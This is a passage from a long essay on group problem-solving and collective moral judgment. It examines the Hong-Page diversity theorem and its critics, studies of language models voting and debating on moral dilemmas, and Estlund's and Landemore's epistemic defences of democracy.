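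Grim and colleagues found that a different measure of diversity explains the result better. Hong and Page counted two solvers as completely different if their lists disagreed in every position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 counted as completely different even though they use the same steps. The benefit seems to depend instead on how many different step lengths a team has between its members. When the researchers built teams to cover as many step lengths as possible, these teams did significantly better than random ones, which should not happen if randomness were the source of the benefit. Singer makes a similar case against Thompson in a separate article.

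A team of top performers can cover few of the possible step lengths. On one of the rings, the nine best solvers all used steps of 4 and 12, and together they had only five of the 12 possible lengths. Nine solvers chosen at random would be expected to have about 11.

### When the best solvers win

The heights in this simulation are completely random, so a solver that does well on one ring will probably do no better than average on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that its top performers are just the luckiest. We expect an expert's skill to carry over to new cases, so someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's.

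They therefore made the landscape smoother by setting random heights only at scattered points and joining them with straight slopes. Neighbouring solutions then have similar values, as they do in many real problems where small changes bring small improvements. On smoother landscapes, the solvers that did well on one ring also tended to do well on another, so calling them experts made more sense. Nearly all of them used a step of 1, which is good for climbing a slope, and on the smoother landscapes most also used a step of 12, which can cross a valley.

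When the random points were more than about four steps apart on average, teams of the best solvers beat random teams by a small margin. With an average gap of six steps, the teams of the best solvers scored 0.760 and the random teams 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other changes favoured the random teams again. With an average gap of eight steps, they again outperformed the teams of top performers when solvers could use step lengths up to 24 instead of 12. They also did better when teams were larger, and in tournaments, where all members start from the same solution and the best result becomes everyone's next starting point. Teams that mixed top performers with random solvers were in many respects better than teams of either kind alone.

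So neither diversity nor ability wins in general, even in very simple models. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. The small margins and frequent reversals in Grim and colleagues' results support that caution.

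### Whether numbers trump ability

Landemore extends the theorem with a claim she calls the "Numbers Trump Ability Theorem". She argues that if diversity matters more than ability, and nobody can predict which perspectives a future problem will require, the easiest way to get enough diversity is to include everyone.

Romaniega objects that this is not really a theorem, and that it neglects ability. In Hong and Page's model, adding a member can make the group do worse, even though no solver ever makes a solution worse. Suppose one solver can go straight from a to d but cannot move from b, and a newcomer can only move from a to b. If the newcomer goes first, the group gets stuck at b, although it would have reached d without her. Including everyone solves this problem only if somebody in the population can move on from b, and the theorem assumes that somebody can.

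Real people also make mistakes. Suppose a fourth solver, who wrongly replaces c with b and leaves everything else alone, joins the three in the table. Suppose also that discussion ends in deadlock when one solver undoes the previous solver's change, leaving the solution as it was before either change. At c, solver 1 wants to move to d and the new solver wants to move to b. If each is equally likely to act first, the group fails to reach d half the time from every starting point other than d, and its average value falls from 1 to about 0.84.

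Romaniega proves a general result of this kind, which he calls "ability trumps diversity". The members of one group never make a solution worse, while the other group has one member who makes one solution worse. The first group always finds the best solution, and the second sometimes fails. He does not claim that the theorem applies to society, and its name is misleading, because for every solution but the best, his "ability" group still has a member who can improve on it. But the theorem does show how heavily the original result depends on the assumption that nobody ever makes a solution worse.

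Landemore replies to critics of inclusion that one more uninformed voice may delay a discussion but will not corrupt its outcome, because deliberation filters out bad ideas. This is plausible for some bad ideas, such as a proposal based on an obvious arithmetic error. But a group can filter out bad ideas only if enough of its members can recognise them, so the reply still depends on ability. Romaniega thinks a corrected theorem would favour including everyone above some threshold of competence, which would be a form of epistocracy. He doesn't endorse that conclusion either, because he thinks the underlying theorems reveal very little.

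### The diversity prediction identity

The value of diversity is clearer when people estimate something independently and their answers are averaged. The simulation study *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating quantities, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems.

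Page often pairs the theorem with an exact identity about averages. Let *sᵢ* be the estimate of voter *i*, *c* the average of all *n* estimates, and *θ* the true value. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)².

The squared error of the voters' average estimate *c* equals their average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Each voter's error *sᵢ* − *θ*, where *sᵢ* is the voter's estimate and *θ* is the true value, equals (*sᵢ* − *c*) + (*c* − *θ*). When this sum is squared and averaged over all voters, the cross term 2(*sᵢ* − *c*)(*c* − *θ*) disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero.

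The estimates can be credences, the probabilities that people or models give to a claim. Suppose three models give credences of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to a true moral claim, so the right value is 1. Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average about 0.187. The variance of the credences is about 0.027. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 0.16, which is the squared error of the average credence of 0.6.

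Variance is never negative, so by the identity a pooled forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. Landemore concludes from the identity that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error by as much as one more unit of average ability. That would be true if one quantity could change while the other stayed fixed, but Romaniega points out that both depend on the same estimates. The table gives several sets of credences in the same true claim.

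| Credences | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.187 | 0.027 | 0.160 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.267 | 0.107 | 0.160 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.337 | 0.087 | 0.250 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |

The first three panels are equally accurate, though their diversity ranges from 0 to 0.107. The panel at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 has more than three times the variance of the panel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a larger error. The most accurate panel has no diversity. Page himself has made a similar point, in a book that warns against choosing forecasters simply because they disagree as much as possible.

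Averaging also helps less with credences than with quantities. When people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out. But nobody can give a true claim a credence above 1, so all the errors are in the same direction. In the example, the three credences miss the truth by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.4, and the pooled credence also misses by 0.4. Pooling improves the squared score only because squaring penalises large misses heavily. Pooling protects users from relying on a single model that happens to be badly wrong, but it cannot bring the panel closer to the truth than its members are on average.

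### Language models as solvers

A panel of copies of the best available model resembles the losing team in Hong and Page's theorem. The resemblance is imperfect because a language model picks its words partly at random, so a second run may improve on a solution that the first could not. Still, repeated revision often stalls, as it did in the experiments by Rance and colleagues.

Their tests of switching between three models closely resemble a diverse relay. Switching made runs less likely to get stuck early, as the theorem would suggest, but it also led some runs away from right answers. The theorem assumes that such losses never happen. A relay of models would work much better with a reliable check that rejected every change for the worse, but ethics has no such check.

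The simulations also suggest that combining one or two strong models with others that approach problems differently could be better than using only the models with the highest scores. The highest-scoring models tend to make the same mistakes, so a team of them may resemble the nine solvers with only five step lengths. For a question about animal farming, a developer might count the distinct considerations the models raise between them, such as the killing of male chicks or the livelihoods of farmers. This would be more informative than counting how often their verdicts differ.

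The theorem cannot apply to a choice between only two verdicts, because its assumptions then contradict one another. Suppose "wrong" is the correct answer and "permissible" the only alternative. Under the theorem's assumptions, some solver moves from "permissible" to "wrong" and no solver moves back, so the solver that makes this move reaches the right answer from both starting points. But another assumption is that no solver always succeeds. The theorem could apply only to a search among three or more solutions, such as possible policies on farming or versions of an argument, for the best one.

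Even then, the solvers have to agree on what counts as an improvement, and people in moral disputes usually do not. Romaniega illustrates this with two political philosophers. On his reading, John Rawls accepted that reasonable people rank the options differently but thought they could still agree on the best one. Gerald Gaus doubted they would agree even on that.

Neither view meets the theorem's conditions. Suppose two models take turns looking for the best policy on eggs, starting from a country that keeps its hens in cages. The first proposes free-range farms. If the second judges policies mainly by the price of food, it will rate this as worse and propose cages again. The relay can fail even if both models agree that ending egg farming would be best. The second might predict that free-range farms would make people more comfortable about eating eggs and so delay the end of egg farming.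 It would then go back to cages.

Models can share a standard for parts of the problem. They may all rate an argument higher when somebody corrects a false statement about hens or removes a contradiction, and on such tasks a varied team could do better than copies of its best member. For the other parts, whoever runs the panel could write a standard into every model's instructions, for example that less suffering is always better. The models would then share a standard, but choosing it would already settle much of the moral question.

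## Voting and discussion among models on moral dilemmas

The solvers in Hong and Page's relay pass on only a solution, but members of a jury also give one another reasons before they vote. A discussion among language models is partly like a vote, because several models give verdicts, and partly like a single long reflection, because each model builds on what the others have written.

### What discussion does to a vote

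Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, treat discussion as an exchange of evidence, which they define to include arguments and intuitions as well as facts. Each voter adds up the evidence she has and votes for the answer it favours. In a discussion, she shares some of her evidence and absorbs some of what others share.

A vote without discussion can use evidence badly. Evidence that many voters have counts too heavily because it affects many votes, and a well-informed voter has no more influence than a poorly informed one. Some pieces of evidence also support a conclusion only when combined. One voter may know how severely the hens on an egg farm suffer, while another has a good argument that such suffering matters more than people's enjoyment of eggs. Each can conclude that buying the eggs is wrong only after hearing from the other.

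Discussion also makes verdicts more alike and so less independent, though this may be worthwhile. Suppose three voters each have one private piece of evidence, all equally strong, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's basic model, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time without discussion. If they share all their evidence, they all vote the same way, so the panel effectively casts a single vote, but that vote rests on all three pieces of evidence and is right 67 per cent of the time.

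Discussion can make a panel less accurate if it spreads only some of the evidence. Suppose the members of a very large panel start with the same kind of private evidence, and only one piece spreads to everyone, perhaps because it is easy to explain. Each voter's competence rises from 0.60 to 0.64, but the panel's accuracy falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 69 per cent, because the shared piece can sway most of the votes at once when it is misleading.

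Dietrich and Spiekermann find that discussion can lower accuracy when voters start with entirely separate evidence, when they share very little but absorb nearly everything, or when some evidence is far easier to share or absorb than the rest. In each case, widespread evidence counts too heavily. A simple moral rule is probably easier to pass on than a careful weighing of a case's details, so the rule could spread through a discussion even if it is the weaker consideration.

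The benefits also depend on voters exchanging reasons. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) analyses models that only count one another's answers. Suppose a model's belief is equivalent to having seen six votes for the right answer and four for the wrong one. It then reads five more answers, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its expected belief in the right answer is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected belief stays the same over any number of rounds. Such discussion brings the models closer together without making them more accurate on average. In their tests, mostly on factual questions, voting without debate did about as well as debate or better.

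### Five models and a car without brakes

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models, from xAI, Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, 1,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes must either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each model first voted privately. If the models disagreed, they read one another's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 36.4 per cent of the dilemmas before debate and on 94.7 per cent by the end.

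Todorov and colleagues used average human preference as the standard. For each of nine attributes, such as whether the potential victims were humans or animals, they estimated how much the attribute changed a group's chance of being saved. They then measured how far this estimate was from the one for people.

| Attribute | Gap before debate | Gap after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.030 | 0.368 |
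| Obeying the law or not | 0.758 | 0.995 |
| Number of lives | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| Social status | 0.010 | 0.169 |
| Passengers or pedestrians | 0.475 | 0.578 |
| Fitness | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| Swerving or staying on course | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Sex | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.209 | 0.315 |

Before the debate, the models' combined preference for saving humans over animals was strong but not absolute, almost the same as people's. Afterwards, all five models saved the humans nearly every time. Todorov and colleagues conclude that debate turned graded preferences into simple rules.

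The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of debate. It sets 5,000 individual votes against 1,000 group decisions, and when the individual votes are pooled, models that depart from human opinion in opposite directions cancel one another out. Taken one at a time, the models had an average gap of 0.277 before the debate and 0.313 after it, a much smaller rise. Group decisions also tend to be more extreme than the votes behind them, even without debate. If five models each independently save the humans in 80 per cent of dilemmas, a simple majority saves them in 94 per cent. Comparing the decisions reached after debate with a majority of the first votes would show how much the discussion contributed.

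The models influenced one another. Starting in the minority multiplied a model's odds of changing its vote by almost 27, which would raise a 2 per cent chance of switching to about 35 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen, which had been closest to human opinion, changed its vote in 34.4 per cent of dilemmas and ended about as far from human opinion as the other models. But a model in the minority faces both more opponents and more opposing arguments, so it is unclear from this result which of the two changed its vote.

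A larger gap between the models' votes and human opinion also doesn't mean worse moral judgment, and Todorov and colleagues decline to say that the decisions became morally worse. Before the debate, the models' votes on average gave almost no weight to sex. Afterwards, they slightly favoured saving one sex over the other. This brought them very close to human opinion, but many people would consider the change morally worse. Conversely, someone who believes that a human life always outweighs an animal's would regard the new rule about humans and animals as progress.

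Discussion among models has a clearer record on questions with an agreed answer. Todorov and colleagues cite an experiment by Ki and colleagues in which combining several models' perspectives through debate improved accuracy about different cultures and made it more even across them, although a Western bias remained. If conventionalism is true, so that local norms decide what is right, results like these count as moral progress. On a realist view, they show only that the models became better at describing what people believe.

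### Copies of one model

Discussion can change verdicts even when the members of a group are identical. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five, and try to agree. After six rounds, each copy privately rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same model gave when working alone.

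In groups, the models were more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit. Across all dilemmas the shift was 0.31 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4. When someone had to harm the victim directly, the shift was 0.59, or a factor of about 1.8. When the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch, the shift was not significant. All six models moved in the same direction, though the change in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three. The shift did not differ significantly between pairs and groups of three.

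The study had no answer key, so whether the shift was an improvement depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian would probably welcome it, but someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a means would not. Groups of people shift in the same direction, apparently because they become more sensitive to consequences, but the causes seem to vary among models. GPT-4.1 became more likely to endorse breaking a moral rule when the benefits were large. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, groups of Meta's Llama 3.3 also came to favour decisions with the worst overall outcomes more, which no utilitarian would defend. Their evidence about the causes is sometimes inconsistent. The paper's text reports that equal concern for everyone rose in groups overall, but its table shows a fall in three models and no clear change in the other three.

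A vote among copies converges on the answer the model gives most often. These results suggest that discussion among the same copies can change that answer without any outside evidence. Some of the shift may come from the additional reasoning a group does over six rounds of writing, rather than from the exchange between copies. Researchers could separate the two effects by having a single copy reflect alone for the same number of words.

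### Who speaks first

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) drew 1,000 dilemmas from the Reddit forum used in their rewording tests, choosing those that most divided commenters. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had up to four rounds to debate who was at fault. In one format, the models answered at the same time and then read one another's answers. In the other, they took turns, so later speakers saw earlier verdicts before giving their own.

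When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1 per cent of its debates with Claude and 0.6 per cent of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was the most likely to adopt the other model's verdict. Its debates with Claude ended in immediate agreement nearly 90 per cent of the time if Claude spoke first, but only about 40 per cent of the time if GPT-4.1 did.

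Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate a language model's tendency to repeat itself, which they call inertia, from its tendency to follow others, which they call conformity.

| Factor by which the odds of a verdict rise | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave that verdict in the previous round | 8.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Each other model that has already given it in this round | 9.2 | 1.03 | 5.2 |

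The order in which the models speak has no bearing on who was at fault, so verdicts that change with that order limit the models' accuracy, as did verdicts that changed with the wording. The experiment had no answer key, and its three models are old and did not use extended reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that reasons mattered as well as numbers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list up to five values behind each verdict, such as honest communication or personal autonomy. When two models began a simultaneous debate in disagreement and ended it in agreement, the overlap between their values grew by 30 to 60 per cent, compared with 6 to 17 per cent when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty after changing their verdicts. But a model that simply gave in could also borrow its opponent's reasons to justify the new verdict.

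Models don't always agree after discussion. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve agents play the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone dissenter persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man of murder. Seventeen of 18 runs ended without a unanimous verdict. The agents cited most of the evidence in every run, but the amount they cited did not predict how many votes changed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, about one vote changed per run, even when the jurors were told to keep an open mind. The same instructions raised the average for Llama 4 Scout from two vote changes per run to six.

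Ersoz attributes this difference to heavier training on human ratings in GPT-4o, but the two models differ in many other ways. The set-up probably explains much of the deadlock, since most runs gave each juror a personality, biases and an opening vote. The only unanimous verdict, an acquittal, came in a run without assigned votes. The experiment used the film's plot as its standard, so it tested whether the agents behaved like the characters, not whether they judged the case well.

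### Weighting models by their agreement

A panel can also pool moral ratings without discussion and give more weight to reliable models. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with 42,501 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. Models scored each act's acceptability from 0 to 1 under five approaches to ethics, including utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules.

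The method starts with a guess about how each model scores acceptable and unacceptable acts. It uses these guesses to estimate the probability that each act is acceptable, then uses those probabilities to revise the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Models whose scores clearly and consistently separate acceptable from unacceptable acts get more influence.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by adding a fake model that scored every act 0 or 1 at random. Under simple averaging, the fake model matched the panel's result more closely than any real model did, because its extreme scores outweighed the others' moderate ones. The weighted method gave the fake model very little weight, which makes it useful protection against noise.

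But like the Dawid-Skene method in Kohli's test, it probably overrates models that share a mistake, because it compares models with their own consensus. Yuan and colleagues openly aim for coherence rather than correctness. They also retrained part of Llama 2 13B to agree better with the panel. On deontology, the model's agreement score rose from 38 to 59 out of 100, which would be an improvement in moral judgment only if the panel was right. When the panel consisted of four versions of Llama, its consensus was weak and the same retraining failed.

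### Finding out why a verdict changed

A numerical summary of a group's opinions can change people's moral judgments, even without any arguments. In an experiment reported in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), participants judged a dilemma, and then some saw how divided a group was about it, how certain its members were, or both. Each kind of summary made participants more likely to strengthen or weaken their judgments than those who saw none.

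A complete record of a discussion among language models can help trace why votes change. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes ADEPT, a system in which models play the members of an ethics committee. Two six-member panels considered how a hospital should allocate scarce ventilators during the Covid pandemic. The second panel replaced the first panel's Catholic bioethicist and care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal specialist. Both panels chose the same policy by four votes to two, but three of the four members who sat on both voted differently in the second. The record links the intensive-care nurse's change to the legal specialist's new argument that taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another might be illegal.

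A good discussion should change votes in this way, provided the argument is sound. A record of the discussion lets people check the argument, which matters because some characters cited studies that do not exist. But each panel ran only once, so the nurse might have voted differently in a second run even without hearing about the law.

A better experiment, which is impossible with a person, would ask a model for a first verdict, then restart it many times from that point and vary what it sees next.

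| What the model sees after its first verdict | What a change of verdict would indicate |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but it has time to think again | The effect of further thought |
| Four opposing verdicts without reasons | The effect of numbers |
| One opposing verdict with a new argument | Mainly the effect of the argument |
| Four opposing verdicts with that same argument | Any increase over a single opponent is due to numbers |
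| One opposing verdict with a flawed argument | Whether bad arguments work as well as good ones |

Suppose 5 per cent of runs change their answer after thinking again, 10 per cent after one opponent's argument, and 40 per cent after four opponents make the same argument. Most of the changes in the last case would then be a response to the number of opponents. Deferring to a larger number is reasonable if the opponents are competent and independent, but when four copies of one model make the same argument, the last three add very little to the first.

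Researchers could get a partial standard of correctness by planting flaws in some of the arguments that models discuss, such as a false statement about hens, a contradiction or an invented study. They could then count how often models switch towards the flawed arguments and how often towards sound ones. If models switch more often towards the sound ones, that is some reason to trust discussion on moral questions too. The test could not cover purely moral mistakes, because researchers would need to know the right answer to be sure that they had planted a mistake.

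## Estlund and Landemore on why many should decide

Two well-known defences of democracy give a central role to discussion before a vote. Estlund uses it in *Democratic Authority* to explain why even a democracy's mistaken laws can bind people. Landemore uses it in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to argue that a large public makes better decisions than any small elite would. Landemore is concerned with accuracy, or how often decisions are correct, while Estlund is mainly concerned with legitimacy in a broad sense, which covers both the state's permission to enforce its decisions and people's duty to obey them.

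### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund starts from an old comparison between politics and medicine. It would be stupid to let passers-by vote on a life-and-death operation, and political decisions can lead to deaths too. Without denying that politics has right answers or that some people know them better than others, he replies that a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than her skill, and most people have never consented to their government. Inferring that people should be in charge because they know best is what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy.

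Estlund thinks atheists could object to coercion based on Catholic doctrine even if the pope really did know what God wants governments to do. If such knowledge alone gave religious leaders a right to rule, they could rule everyone who mistakenly but understandably doubts them.

He therefore adopts an acceptability requirement, under which any justification for political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy and vicious points of view don't qualify, so a justification need not satisfy Nazis. A mistaken point of view can still qualify, since otherwise whoever had the truth could ignore everyone else. Estlund does not say exactly where the boundary between qualified and unqualified views lies, and he concedes in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* that he has offered little argument for the requirement itself.

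If the requirement is right, even a true claim to superior wisdom may not justify giving anyone more power. Estlund calls such claims invidious comparisons, and he expects that somebody with a qualified point of view will doubt the wisdom of any group proposed as wise rulers.

Estlund's own theory, epistemic proceduralism, takes the jury trial as its model. After an acquittal, vigilantes have a duty not to punish the defendant, and after a conviction, the jailer has a duty not to let him go. Within limits, these duties hold even if the jury was wrong. But they wouldn't hold if the jury had decided at random, so a verdict's authority comes partly from the procedure's tendency to get things right.

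Estlund applies this to a tax law that charges someone more than is just. The legislature passed the law after a proper debate, in which it heard her objections but answered them badly. She still has to pay, provided the tax leaves her enough for a decent life.

| Premise of Estlund's argument | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Some political decisions are better than others, whatever the vote | Accuracy |
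| Power over others needs a justification that all qualified points of view can accept | Legitimacy |
| Any claim that a particular group is wiser is open to a qualified objection | Legitimacy |
| Democracy with public discussion decides better than a random choice | Accuracy |
| All qualified points of view can accept that it does, and could not all accept that any alternative does better | Both |
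| It would be wrong to refuse consent to the authority of such a procedure | Legitimacy |

The last premise is necessary because most citizens have never agreed to obey. Consent given under threat is void, and Estlund argues that a refusal can be void too, if it was wrong to refuse. Suppose a friend who has often helped you asks you to clear out her garage under her direction, and you wrongly refuse. He thinks you are still under her authority, as if you had said yes. This does not extend to your property, so if you wrongly refuse to lend her your car, she still may not take it. Since people badly need working courts and governments, he thinks they would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent jury system or a decent democracy.

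This may be the hardest step to accept. Many people would deny that someone who wrongly refuses to make a promise is bound as if she had made it.

### What Estlund relies on instead of the jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls jury theorems the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy. Estlund's argument doesn't rely on them. It requires only that democracy do better than a random choice and not much worse than any undemocratic arrangement. He grants that the ignorant may often outvote the enlightened, and that democracy may not be the most accurate system available.

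Estlund doubts that voters are better than chance, because they may share prejudices and because the meaning of "chance" depends on how a ballot divides up the options. He does not think their lack of independence is the main problem with the theorem. He also points out that two legislatures cannot both be right on more than half of the issues on which they disagree. The same is true of the two main parties in the US Congress, which vote against each other on many issues. If one party is right on 60 per cent of these issues but holds only 45 per cent of the seats, the average member is right on 49 per cent of them.

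Estlund's alternative is discussion, which he illustrates with the story of the blind men and the elephant. Suppose three men each touch a different part of the animal, and each narrows it down to four equally likely species. Only the elephant is on all three lists. Each man gives it a probability of one quarter, so all three vote that the animal is not an elephant, and they are wrong. Telling them how the others voted would only make them more confident in that answer. But if they describe what they felt, they can work out that only an elephant fits.

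Estlund explains when discussion works by imagining an ideal version in which everyone has unlimited time, nobody can threaten anyone, all recognise a good reason when they hear one, and all take seriously even views that nobody present holds. He does not want real politics to imitate it. If one side gains an unfair advantage, calm reasoning by the other side may not correct the distortion. Suppose egg producers buy nearly all the advertising before a referendum on hen cages. A noisy protest would make the debate even less like the ideal, but it might bring the result closer to what the ideal debate would have produced.

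Estlund argues that we can often judge whether a method tends to find right answers without first knowing what they are. For example, we can expect biology students who work together on a test to do better than any of them would alone, even if we haven't seen the questions. But Williams argues that a democratic procedure's ability to track justice is as hard to evaluate as its decisions. The biology example does not fully answer him. We trust cooperation on tests partly because we have seen the results of marked tests, and we rarely have known answers against which to check moral and political judgments.

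Estlund does have a partial answer key, a list of six disasters he calls primary bads, which every qualified point of view would want to avoid: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Justified wars, such as wars of self-defence, don't count. He kept the list short and varied, and limited it to very serious evils, so that success in avoiding them would be some evidence of competence on other matters. The list leaves out some serious injustices, such as apartheid, and doesn't depend on any particular theory of justice.

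Mistakes about these disasters also count for more than ordinary mistakes. Suppose a democracy faces ten yes-or-no decisions about disasters and a thousand ordinary ones, and gets 80 per cent of the first kind right but only 45 per cent of the second. If each decision about a disaster counts 50 times as much as an ordinary one, its weighted score is

(10 × 50 × 0.80 + 1,000 × 0.45) / (10 × 50 + 1,000) ≈ 0.57,

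which is better than tossing a coin. If each counts only ten times as much, the score is 0.48, which is worse. Estlund does not propose any weights.

Estlund also does not test democracy against his list, because he offers a philosophical framework and leaves the evidence to others. The economist Amartya Sen has provided some of it, observing that functioning democracies with a free press do not have major famines. Estlund infers from Sen's work that if democracies prevent famines, many voters must care about people other than themselves, because a famine usually threatens only a small part of a country's population and a majority that voted purely in its own interest could ignore it.

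Avoiding all six disasters would have little bearing on some moral questions, such as whether to end animal farming. A society could avoid all six for centuries and still get that question wrong.

### From many perspectives to one vote

None of this explains why so many people should take part. Estlund considers rule by a handful of people chosen at random, which wouldn't require claiming that anyone is wiser than anyone else. He objects that a few people would think of fewer of the relevant considerations than many people would. This supports letting everyone join the discussion, but it doesn't show that everyone should vote. Estlund admits this, and sees nothing especially undemocratic in having a random sample of citizens vote after everyone has had a chance to speak.

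Landemore gives numbers a larger role. In *Hélène Landemore*, a review of *Democratic Reason*, Pitkin explains that Landemore divides earlier thinkers into "talkers", who attribute a group's intelligence to discussion, and "counters", who attribute it to adding up many judgments. Her own argument uses both. In the later chapter *The Argument for Democracy*, inclusive discussion comes first and majority rule follows.

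In the first stage, people look for solutions and test one another's arguments. Cognitive diversity matters most here. La Vie des idées quotes Landemore's definition of it as a "capacity to see the world from different points of view". According to the Living Library's *Democratic Reason*, she concludes that including more people improves discussion more than raising each person's competence does. Her reason, which also underlies her "Numbers Trump Ability" claim, is that nobody can pick the useful perspectives in advance.

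The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one person with a given perspective, which shows how far a group's size can replace deliberate selection of its members.

| Share of the population with the perspective | 12 people | 150 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.78 | over 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

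A jury of 12 will probably miss a perspective that one person in a hundred has, while an assembly of 150 will probably include it. This argument does not depend on Hong and Page's disputed theorem, but it is also weaker, because it shows only that somebody could raise the point, and the others may not recognise its value. If one member of an assembly knows that hatcheries kill male chicks, the rest can check. If she has a moral insight that nobody else shares, she may have no way to demonstrate it, and she has only one of the 150 votes.

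Landemore answers doubts about discussion partly with a theory from the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. They think people who reason alone mostly look for arguments for what they already believe, but that people judge each other's arguments fairly well. If so, a person who reflects alone for longer may just find more support for her initial view, while a group discussion can correct that view, but only if its members disagree.

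The second stage is a vote, because discussion rarely ends in unanimity. Landemore's case for majority rule draws on Condorcet's theorem, on diversity, and on the "miracle of aggregation", the idea that if ignorant voters guess at random, their errors roughly cancel out and a small informed minority decides the result. If 9,800 out of 10,000 voters guess and the other 200 know the right answer, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each of the 9,800 has a 52 per cent chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority is right only about 3 per cent of the time.

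A shared lean towards error is therefore the greatest danger in the second stage. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that the public leans this way on economic policy, for example by underestimating the benefits of foreign trade. Discussion might correct such an error or spread it.

Discussion also makes votes less independent, as Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples showed, so Landemore cannot simply add the accuracy gained from discussion to the accuracy gained from voting.

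She also needs a stronger conclusion than Estlund does. She claims that, under the right conditions, democracy has an advantage over every version of rule by the few. If a democracy were right 60 per cent of the time and some council of experts 65 per cent, her claim would be false. Estlund's argument could survive, since democracy would still do better than chance and not much worse than the council. If the gap were large enough, even his argument could fail, because he allows that when enough is at stake, such as the survival of the human race, people may have to act on reasons that not every qualified point of view accepts.

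Estlund and Landemore both assume, as all epistemic democrats must, that at least some political questions have correct answers. Estlund tries to assume as little as possible about moral truth. He argues that anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust already accepts that it is true that sex discrimination is unjust, and that he needs no stronger kind of moral truth than this. The list of disasters also helps, because few people who doubt that questions about abortion or taxation have correct answers would also doubt that a government should prevent a famine if it easily can. Their doubts still limit how many decisions either argument covers.

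### Assemblies chosen by lot

In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore defends giving power to assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, such as the 150 people who drew up climate proposals for the French government in 2019 and 2020. Such assemblies fit her first stage, since a random sample roughly preserves the diversity of the public, while elections tend to favour people with similar backgrounds and careers. They fit the second less well, because a vote among 150 gains much less from numbers than a vote among millions.

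A lottery also raises the question of what gives 150 strangers the right to make laws for everyone else, which their accuracy can't settle. According to *Landemore* (2021), a critical post on the blog Equality by Lot, Landemore's answer is that the assembly is properly authorised if a majority of voters approve the use of the lottery. The post criticises her for giving discussion only a minor part in this account of legitimacy, when it was so prominent earlier in the book. That minor part seems reasonable, because although good discussion can make an assembly wiser, inferring a right to rule from its wisdom would be the expert/boss fallacy, just as it would be for a wise individual.

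### The dispute with epistocracy

Estlund popularised the word "epistocracy" for rule by the knowledgeable, a proposal he takes more seriously than most democrats do. Plato wanted a few wise people to rule, but Aristotle replied that even the wisest person might decide better with several others than alone. The top scorer on an exam, for example, would usually do better with help from the next few.

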